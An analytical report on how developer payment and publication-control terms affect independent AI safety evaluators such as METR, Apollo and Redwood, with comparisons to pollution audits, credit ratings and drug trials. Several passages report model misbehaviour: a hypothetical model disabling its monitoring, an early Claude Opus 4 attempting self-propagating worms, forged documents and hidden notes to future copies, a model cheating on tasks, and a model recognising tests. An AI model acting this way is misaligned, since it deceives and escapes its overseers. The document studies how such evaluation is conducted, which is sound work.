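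Developers sometimes give evaluators more time than originally agreed. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that they could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report, bringing the total to six days. METR got this extra time without charging a fee. However, an evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill can't insist on an extension when the developer is in a hurry or dislikes the early findings.

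The counterargument is that an unpaid evaluator can walk away more easily. The Apollo case partly supports this, because it shows how useful it is for an evaluator to refuse to endorse a rushed test. But Apollo generally charges for its work, and it still declined to give a formal assessment. (It may have kept any fee for the testing it did do, so this doesn't show that it sacrificed money.)

If METR turned down an engagement, it would also lose the chance to study the model, which is the work it exists to do. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to short testing windows and limited access.

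Threatening to leave helps an evaluator only if the developer wants to keep it. A developer that can release the model without any outside test, or hire someone less demanding, may not care much. A famous evaluator probably has more power than an unknown one, regardless of what they charge, because people will ask why its name is missing from the system card.

A fee can still help an evaluator make better use of a short window by paying for more staff, though donations could pay for them too. Ten people working for one week provide 50 days of labour, compared with 40 from two people working for four weeks. For GPT-5, Microsoft's red team had more than 70 experts working over several weeks, according to miclchen, though Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and so hardly independent. More staff can't make the model run faster or raise a usage cap, and some experiments can't begin until others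 have finished.

A minimum period set by law would help more than a fee or a threat to leave, because the evaluator would no longer have to bargain for time. The EU's Code is a start, but it is voluntary, and its 20-day minimum applies to "most" evaluations, so a developer could argue that a particular one is exempt. A better rule would also specify which version of the model the evaluator gets and how much use is allowed. Otherwise, a developer could comply by providing an outdated checkpoint with a low usage cap.

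## Who decides what is published

An outside evaluator may need the developer's permission to publish its findings. Developers have good reason to want some control, because a report on an unreleased model can contain trade secrets or instructions for getting past a safeguard. But a developer could also use that control to hide unfavorable findings, and how easily it could do so depends on the contract.

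### Approval, redaction and comment

An approval right lets a developer block publication of an evaluator's text. A redaction right lets the developer remove only specified kinds of confidential information. A right to comment lets the developer read the draft and object to it, but the evaluator decides what to change.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model switched off its own monitoring in 12% of test runs by changing an obscure setting in the developer's software. A developer with an approval right could block the whole report, and the public might never learn that it existed. A developer with a redaction right could delete the name of the setting but would have to leave the 12% figure and the evaluator's conclusion. A developer with a right to comment might point out that a software fault had caused a third of the cases, and the evaluator could then check this, correct the figure to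 8% and publish.

A developer's right to redact confidential information is almost as strong as a right to approve publication if the confidential categories are wide enough. If they include everything an unreleased model does, the developer can delete the 12% as well.

A developer can also use an approval right sparingly. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and not interfere with conclusions about risk. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any such conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR had also needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November.

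When developers have the right to approve reports before publication, the published reports can mislead readers even if each one is honest. If evaluators write ten reports, three of them adverse, and developers block two of the adverse ones, the public sees one adverse report in eight (12.5%) instead of three in ten (30%).

### OpenAI's contract excerpts

In November 2025 OpenAI published some of the terms that outside testers agree to before a model's release. It calls them "illustrative excerpts", so a particular evaluator's contract may be stricter or looser.

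In most of the text, the evaluator is called the "Supplier", a business that performs "Services" for OpenAI and produces "Supplier Work Product". The Supplier either keeps the right to use this work for research, publication and teaching or gets that right back from OpenAI under a licence. OpenAI would need to grant a licence only if it had acquired the rights to the work, which suggests that it does so in some of its contracts. The permitted uses must also be non-commercial, which, read literally, would stop a firm from using its findings about an OpenAI model to advertise its own monitoring software.

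Under this clause, the Supplier must submit material to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing or disclosing it. This requirement is separate from the ban on disclosing confidential information, so it applies even to a report that contains none. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and don't limit its reasons for refusing. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but accuracy can be a broad ground for objection. For example, METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely, and a developer could plausibly have called any of them inaccurate.

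OpenAI also defines the outputs of its unreleased models as confidential, along with anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if it isn't public on the proposed publication date, so results from the final version become easier to publish after launch. But the definition includes unreleased "versions and snapshots", and the public never gets the railfree version of a model. The results of testing that version, which are often the most revealing, therefore apparently remain confidential after launch. SecureBio published what it learned from the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI evidently allows some of these results to be published.

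The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator can't show the contract to people who doubt its independence. Readers know that OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR disclosed this in the report, which meant OpenAI had to approve the disclosure too.

The last excerpt uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party" instead of "Supplier", so it may come from a different kind of agreement. Its terms are more generous. Noncommercial researchers can publish results from the generally available version of a model without approval, and most other information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret. But two years is a long time in this field. A confidential fact that OpenAI shared about o1-preview in September 2024 would have become publishable in September 2026, when the company had moved on to GPT-5.6 Sol.

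It is unclear whether unpaid evaluators sign the same terms as paid ones. METR refused a fee for evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol but still did not have full editorial freedom. It calls its agreement a "standard NDA" and says it could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. These terms sound more like the "Researcher" excerpt than the "Supplier" one. Perhaps OpenAI uses one agreement for evaluators it pays and another for those it doesn't, but METR's account is too brief to establish this.

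OpenAI's answers to a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey suggest that evaluators' freedom to publish depends more on when they test a model than on whether they are paid. Evaluators who test a released model on their own can publish without approval, but they need approval to publish results from testing before release. OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into its system cards, although it shows evaluators its summaries in advance. In the same survey, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI selected more generous terms, including a commitment to reproduce an independent report without redactions. But it preferred not to name its evaluators, so outsiders couldn't check this with them.

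Evaluators also restrict what their own staff can say. METR tells employees not to comment on developers based on non-public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. But they should avoid saying, for example, that no developer is close to being able to do a certain task, except in official communications. The restriction makes developers more willing to share secrets with METR, but it also means that an employee worried by something confidential has to get it into an official report.

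### The October 2026 negotiations

These terms became more contentious when developers began inviting evaluators to work inside their offices. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on October 5. The companies feared that evaluators' staff might take secrets to rivals, so they and the evaluators discussed having the developer's employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

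Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with it. Anthropic's reply confirms part of the unnamed sources' account, though those sources may have had a stake in the talks.

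OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

OpenAI's description doesn't fit some of its other work that year. In June, it required approval of METR's report. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes different terms for July and August, when METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose the redactions, although they could in some earlier evaluations. They expected more openness in future. OpenAI called the terms in its description standard practice, though it may have been describing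 those it planned to offer embedded evaluators.

A developer can influence a report without formal power over it. After OpenAI gave feedback on the report about the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. According to Reuters, the evaluators stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents.

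METR took no fee for that investigation, and a ban on approval rights would not have removed this worry.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced a system in which evaluators get more access and more freedom to publish as they move up through three tiers.

In the lowest tier, evaluators do narrow investigations with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give them, and they need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier. CNA reports that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of an earlier report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. It is unclear whether Anthropic pays SecureBio for this work.

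Evaluators in the middle tier see more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds access close to an employee's. Its six embedded staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The exceptions are customers' data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture.

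Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's staff may also work with Anthropic's competitors. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share it, after an internal review, when an assessment requires it. METR also keeps the embedded team's work secret from its other researchers, including those working with Anthropic on different projects.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can only require METR to redact information in "narrow, predefined categories". Press reports don't list these categories, so it is hard to judge how narrow they are. Based on Anthropic's stated reasons for secrecy, they probably cover information that could help malicious actors and commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power and training.

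METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Readers would then know that something was missing, and Anthropic would risk public criticism if it removed a passage merely because it was embarrassing.

METR had done something similar before the tiers existed, when it gave readers an outside opinion on why passages were missing from Anthropic's sabotage report. Its March 2026 review counted five redactions (METR, 2026). Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, and METR pointed out that one of these was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic had made the fifth redaction for public safety, and METR suggested a more accurate label for it. METR thought that revealing the five passages would disadvantage Anthropic without significantly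 improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it qualified this judgment for one passage.

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A regulator can force a bank to change its behaviour and can keep examiners there against the bank's wishes. METR can do neither with an AI company, and its main influence comes from what it can publish. The lack of a veto over publication therefore matters more to METR than it would to a bank examiner.

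Accenture's tier is unclear. Anthropic announced in September that it pays Accenture directly, but the agreement is new, and Clubic reports that newer partnerships start with less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, so Accenture's first reports will probably need Anthropic's approval unless the two companies have agreed on an exception.

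### OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators

OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a month after Anthropic introduced its tiers. The evaluators can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Apollo says it will publish two reports and include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A reader may therefore learn that Apollo thinks a safeguard is weak without seeing the evidence.

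The terms on conversations with staff are stricter. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had ignored a warning from the monitoring system, and OpenAI did not confirm it, Apollo would have to find proof in the records or leave the allegation out. It could still say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

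Apollo may also struggle to hear such things in the first place. OpenAI has a list of employees who can talk to Apollo's team, and if anyone else approaches them, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that interviews with employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the list.

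OpenAI has a reasonable case for checking employees' informal remarks, which may be mistaken or incomplete. But a right to comment would let OpenAI correct mistakes without keeping the allegation out of the report.

Transluce's terms appear more restrictive on another point, because thezvi reports that Transluce can't publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones objects to OpenAI setting different terms for each evaluator. Some variation is sensible, because testing a released model involves fewer secrets than studying training data. But different terms also mean that readers can't assume these evaluators were equally free to report problems.

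### Whether payment explains who can publish

The table compares six engagements from 2026. A dash means that the answer is unclear.

| Engagement | Did the developer pay? | Developer's control over the report | Can the evaluator discuss redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Approval right | — |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Not METR; Redwood — | Redaction right; only a broad summary is public | Not independently |
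| METR at Anthropic | No | Redaction right in predefined categories | Yes |
| SecureBio on Anthropic's risk report | — | Approval right | — |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Yes | Probably an approval right at first | — |
| Apollo at OpenAI | — (generally charges) | Redaction right; limits on using staff conversations | Yes |

METR is the most useful case because it never charges, so payment can't explain why it worked under three quite different sets of publication terms within five months. Apollo, which generally charges, also got better terms from OpenAI in November than METR had in the summer. This comparison is weaker because OpenAI may have become more open with everyone by then, and Apollo may not have charged for this work.

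Accenture, the only evaluator in the table that a developer definitely pays, probably has less freedom than METR. But Anthropic says it kept an approval right because Accenture is new to this work with it. Separating the effect of payment from that of experience would require seeing how Anthropic treats a new evaluator it doesn't pay, or a familiar one it pays.

The length of the relationship seems to matter at Anthropic. METR lists in its updates five pieces of work on Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring in the year before its staff moved in. But a long relationship isn't enough. METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI since its pilot tests of Claude and GPT-4, which it reported in March 2023, and more than three years later OpenAI still required approval of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

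Deeper access can make a developer either more or less willing to let an evaluator publish. An evaluator that sees more secrets can reveal more of them, which is a reason for tighter control. This may be why METR and Redwood could publish only a summary of their work on OpenAI's monitoring, where they had seen internal code. Anthropic, by contrast, gives the most freedom to METR, the evaluator with the most access, presumably because it wouldn't let METR see so much unless it already trusted METR to keep secrets.

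Trust therefore explains Anthropic's tiers better than payment does, but a developer can trust an evaluator for good or bad reasons. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants to check whether new evaluators can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources, which are good reasons to trust them. Expecting lenient reviews would be a bad reason to promote them. The prospect of promotion could also make an evaluator lenient, even if it took no money. SecureBio, for example, knows that Anthropic will see its review before deciding whether to give it more access.

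Anthropic's treatment of METR is some evidence against this worry. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access and freedom than it gave any other evaluator. But METR is the best-known evaluator, and a small organisation that wrote an equally critical review might not have been treated as well.

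Anthropic could reassure smaller evaluators by publishing what they have to do to move up a tier and how long it can take to approve their reports. It could also let evaluators in the lowest tier say publicly when Anthropic has refused them permission to publish. This would reveal no secrets and would make it much harder for Anthropic to block a critical report unnoticed.

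## What payment by the tested party does to findings in other industries

Outsiders rarely know both who paid for an AI evaluation and what the contract allowed the evaluator to publish, so they can't easily tell how much a fee changes the findings. Companies in other industries have paid their own inspectors for decades, and researchers have studied the effects. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

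### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The court that created the system added seemingly sensible safeguards. Audit teams must renew their certificates every two years, no firm can audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

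Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average plant paid about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At these prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors, while a random draw put the other 233 under new rules:

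- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors who came closest to the engineers' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

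Late in the second year, the engineers also rechecked some of the plants that hired their own auditors. Those auditors had no warning that this might happen, so the researchers could see how honestly auditors reported under the ordinary system.

The auditing was not very honest. About 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that the plant met the legal standard. For particles in the air, auditors put only 7% of plants above the limit, while the engineers put 59% above it. Auditors also put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that lets a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range.

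The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors apparently still cheated, since 39% of particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

The result doesn't seem to be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so a firm that fudged its figures for one plant could evidently measure properly at another. When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings directly with the rechecks, the difference was in the same direction, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

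The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and limiting their influence shrinks the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

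### Why the experiment can't isolate the fee

The experiment doesn't show how much of the 80% fall came from stopping inspected companies from paying their inspectors. Every plant under the new rules got a different way of choosing the auditor, a different payer, a higher fee and a chance of rechecks, all at once. The results would look the same whether the improvement came entirely from changing the payer or entirely from the rechecks.

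To isolate the effect of payment, the researchers would have needed another group of plants that chose their own auditors while the central pool paid the fees. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. A plant that chose its own auditor could still look for a lenient one, even if someone else paid. An auditor who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. With rechecks alone, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor find clients.

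Two findings hint at the separate effects, but neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began. The researchers allowed for existing trends, but something else could have changed at the same time. They also found tentative signs that auditors in the ordinary system became more accurate after engineers recently rechecked a plant they audited. Plants still chose and paid these auditors, so rechecking may help even without a change in who pays.

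The experiment is therefore good evidence for a system in which someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator, a common fund pays, and a third party rechecks the work. It is much weaker evidence for METR's policy of refusing fees, under which the developer doesn't pay but still decides whom to invite. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

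### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Until July 1974, the rating agency S&P charged investors for its ratings of how likely companies were to repay their bonds. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its competitor Moody's had done four years earlier.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general change in the economy or the bond market should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why the difference disappeared.

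The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up by a full category. This reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which was worth about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with a greater potential conflict of interest, either because they probably brought in higher fees or because their issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

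The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too strict before 1974, or issuers may have shared more private information with an agency they had hired. A paid AI evaluator might likewise reach a milder conclusion because the developer showed it more. The pattern across bonds makes this explanation less convincing for S&P, though issuers with more to gain would also have had more reason to share information. Because the study covers one agency's switch half a century ago, it is better evidence that payment can affect judgment than of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

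*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) presents preliminary evidence that credit ratings can also be biased when investors pay for them, leaning towards the positions those investors hold. Scrutiny from more sophisticated investors reduced the bias. Informed readers may likewise be the best protection against any bias from an AI evaluator's donors.

### Drug trials and the results that disappear

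Medicine has far more data. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined results from 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. A 27% increase means that if 50 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

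The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

Differences in the usual measures of study quality didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies randomised and followed up patients about as well as other studies, and were more likely to report satisfactory blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A reader who checked only the methods would have missed much of the problem, and someone who judged a paid AI evaluation only by the quality of its tests could make the same mistake.

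Companies may also get better results because they sponsor trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same pairs of antidepressants or antipsychotics under different funders. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

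Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective relative to its competitors when its manufacturer was involved. Involvement here includes an author's ties to the manufacturer, but the effect remained when Oostrom excluded trials linked only by a declared conflict of interest. The result comes mainly from antidepressants, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to establish an effect for those drugs alone.

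The sponsorship effect seems to come more from which trials were published than from any differences in design that Oostrom could observe. For the same pair of drugs, dosage, length and most patient characteristics were similar whoever paid. But sponsored trials were much more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, while the result mattered less for other trials. Oostrom estimated that including the missing trials would remove between half and 90% of the sponsorship effect, depending on how many were missing. These are rough estimates that assume the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones that came to light.

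Unlike some other comparisons, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no association between industry involvement and the size of treatment effects in cardiovascular trials. But only 12% of those trials had no industry funding, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

If missing trials explain most of the effect in medicine, a developer's right of approval over an AI evaluation may be more dangerous than the fee it pays. Medicine adopted a partial remedy in 2005, when leading journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance. The sponsorship effect later shrank, though other reporting rules changed during the same years and may explain some of the decline. AI evaluators could still easily adopt registration by publicly listing each engagement and its planned tests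 before starting work. Even if developers insisted on codenames for unreleased models, the public would notice if a report never appeared.

### An illustrative calculation

In this example with invented figures, an evaluator finds a serious flaw in a developer's model and considers softening its report. Each of the evaluator's clients is worth $1.5 million in fees over the next three years. An honest report would raise the chance of losing this client by 40 percentage points, so its expected cost to the evaluator is 0.4 × $1.5 million, or $600,000.

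Softening the report is also risky, because someone may recheck the model, find the flaw and expose the evaluator. Approval from a discredited evaluator is worth little to its clients, so some may leave. If half left, the expected cost of softening would be the chance of a recheck multiplied by half of the evaluator's total future fees.

| Number of clients | Cost of softening at a 5% chance of a recheck | At 20% | At 50% | Chance above which honesty is cheaper |
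|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $75,000 | $300,000 | $750,000 | 40% |
| 4 | $150,000 | $600,000 | $1.5 million | 20% |
| 20 | $750,000 | $3 million | $7.5 million | 4% |

An evaluator with 20 clients has so much to lose that even a small chance of exposure should keep it honest, but for an evaluator with two clients, honesty costs less than dishonesty only if the chance of a recheck is above 40%.

An evaluator can expect to earn more by softening a report if *r* < *p* / (*s* × *N*), where *r* is the chance of a recheck, *p* is the added chance of losing the client after an honest report, *s* is the share of clients who would leave if the softening were exposed, and *N* is the number of clients. The fee doesn't appear because every client pays the same amount, so halving all the fees would halve both what the evaluator loses by being honest and what it risks by softening.

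Unequal fees do matter. If one of the four clients is worth $4.5 million and the other three are worth $500,000 each, the total is still $6 million, but an honest report about the big client now costs the tester an expected $1.8 million. Honesty is then cheaper only if the chance of a recheck exceeds 60%.

The most doubtful assumption is that clients would leave a discredited evaluator. Plants in Gujarat often wanted a lenient auditor, so perhaps few would have left one who was exposed. If only one client in ten would leave, an evaluator with four equal clients would gain by softening its findings whenever a recheck was less than certain. Developers probably care more than those plants did about whether the public believes their evaluators, but nobody has measured how much more.

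An evaluator that charges nothing and pays its staff from donations loses no fees when it writes a harsh report, but the developer may not invite it to test the next model. If the evaluator would give up $1.5 million in donations to keep three years of access, a rise of 40 percentage points in the chance of losing that access is again equivalent to losing $600,000, and the evaluator has as strong an incentive to soften its report as the paid evaluator does.

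The unpaid evaluator may lose more if someone exposes it, because its donors presumably want candid reports. If it expected $20 million in donations over the three years and would lose half of them, honesty would be cheaper whenever the chance of a recheck was above 6%, compared with 20% for the evaluator with four paying clients. But access may be worth much more than $1.5 million to an organisation that exists to study frontier models. If it is worth $5 million, the unpaid evaluator's threshold also rises to 20%.

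Refusing fees still helps, since a paid evaluator usually risks losing both the money and the access. But evaluators who refuse fees remain under some pressure, as METR and Redwood admitted after editing their report on the Hugging Face attack.

The calculation shows only when the arrangement rewards evaluators for publishing an honest report. Evaluators may not make such calculations or act on them, and many people would publish an honest report whatever the consequences for themselves.

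### What carries over to AI evaluation

AI evaluators resemble the upper rows of the table, because only a handful of developers build frontier models. Having few clients also makes occasional rechecks less of a deterrent. If each report has an independent 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who files false reports on ten plants has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. For an evaluator that softens two reports, the chance is 36%.

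A market with a few well-known inspectors could encourage honesty, since each has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues think such markets give auditors better incentives, but add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without oversight.

AI evaluators can also hope for repeat work, since developers release new models every few months. They need time to learn a developer's systems, as a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books. For work that takes this kind of learning, the Gujarat researchers suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. An AI evaluator with a longer term wouldn't have to learn the developer's systems all over again for each model.

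AI evaluations are harder to recheck than pollution readings because the evidence is private. In Gujarat, an engineer could visit a plant ten days after the auditor and measure the same pollutants. Someone rechecking an AI evaluation may need an unreleased version of the model that lacks safeguards, and the developer decides who gets access. A government could require developers to keep each tested version and give it to a second evaluator on request. That would make rechecks possible, but it wouldn't settle who should pay for the original evaluation.

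AI evaluation also has few settled standards. The limit for particles in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so an auditor who wanted to pass a dirty plant had to write down a false number. An AI evaluator may only have to choose the milder of two defensible interpretations. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, depended heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating. Any bias in AI evaluation is more likely to resemble the small shift in S&P's ratings than the invented readings in Gujarat. A recheck would be less likely to expose it, because a second evaluator might reach a harsher conclusion simply by making a different judgment.

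The outlook is more hopeful in AI because donors fund some of the evaluators. Gujarat's plants chose among private firms that all depended on clients' fees, and no charity tested the same plants for free. In AI, a paid evaluator has to consider that an unpaid one such as METR might test the same model, if the developer allows it.

The fall in pollution is probably the finding least likely to carry over to AI evaluations. About 10% of the plants that submitted audits had lost their electricity or water at least once in the year before the experiment, so they knew that the regulator could penalize them. An AI developer that receives a bad report usually faces no automatic penalty. It therefore has less reason than a polluting plant to want a false report, but also less reason to fix the problems described in an honest one.

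## What the record of paid and unpaid AI evaluations shows

The record does not clearly show that paid evaluators are more lenient than unpaid ones. Apollo Research, which generally charges developers, delivered one of the harshest verdicts on a frontier model. METR, which refuses fees, has admitted leaving unflattering claims out of a report.

### Apollo's verdicts on two Claude models

In May 2025 Anthropic included a warning from Apollo in its system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo had tested an early version of the model for scheming and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to release that version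 publicly or within the company.

A firm that cared mainly about its next contract could have reported the test results and left out the advice. But the advice probably did Anthropic little harm, because it applied to a version Anthropic was still changing. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed the underlying problem, which was that the early version followed harmful instructions too readily. Apollo would have found it harder to give the same advice about the version Anthropic was about to sell.

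In early 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments. Declining was milder than advising against release, but it left Anthropic without a favorable assessment from Apollo just before the launch.

These cases show that Apollo can disappoint a developer. They are weaker evidence about paid evaluation, because Anthropic doesn't state in either system card whether it paid Apollo. A fee is likely because Apollo's policy is to "generally" charge, but that wording allows exceptions.

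The vulnerabilities that Apollo found in OpenAI's Codex auto-review in September are less useful evidence, because Apollo sells a competing tool.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these arguments. The reviews are a good place to look for signs that an unpaid evaluator withholds criticism.

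METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but METR considered several of the claims behind this conclusion weak. For example, Anthropic had argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR marked its agreement with this claim as "Uncertain", partly because the model might recognise the tests as artificial and behave differently. Apollo had encountered the same problem with the same model a few weeks earlier.

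METR also objected to the evidence on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five first answered that this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, so the final result was that none of the 16 believed it. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

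Anthropic told METR privately that its own tests of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than Anthropic had reported. METR published this. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let this through, which reflects well on both organisations.

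Anthropic revised its risk report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommends that readers use the earlier, more critical review. The later review lists the dropped objections, so someone who reads only that review can still see how the criticism changed.

METR (2026) was harsher in its May review of Anthropic's argument about the risk from models that automate research and development. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, this time counting one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed anyway, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

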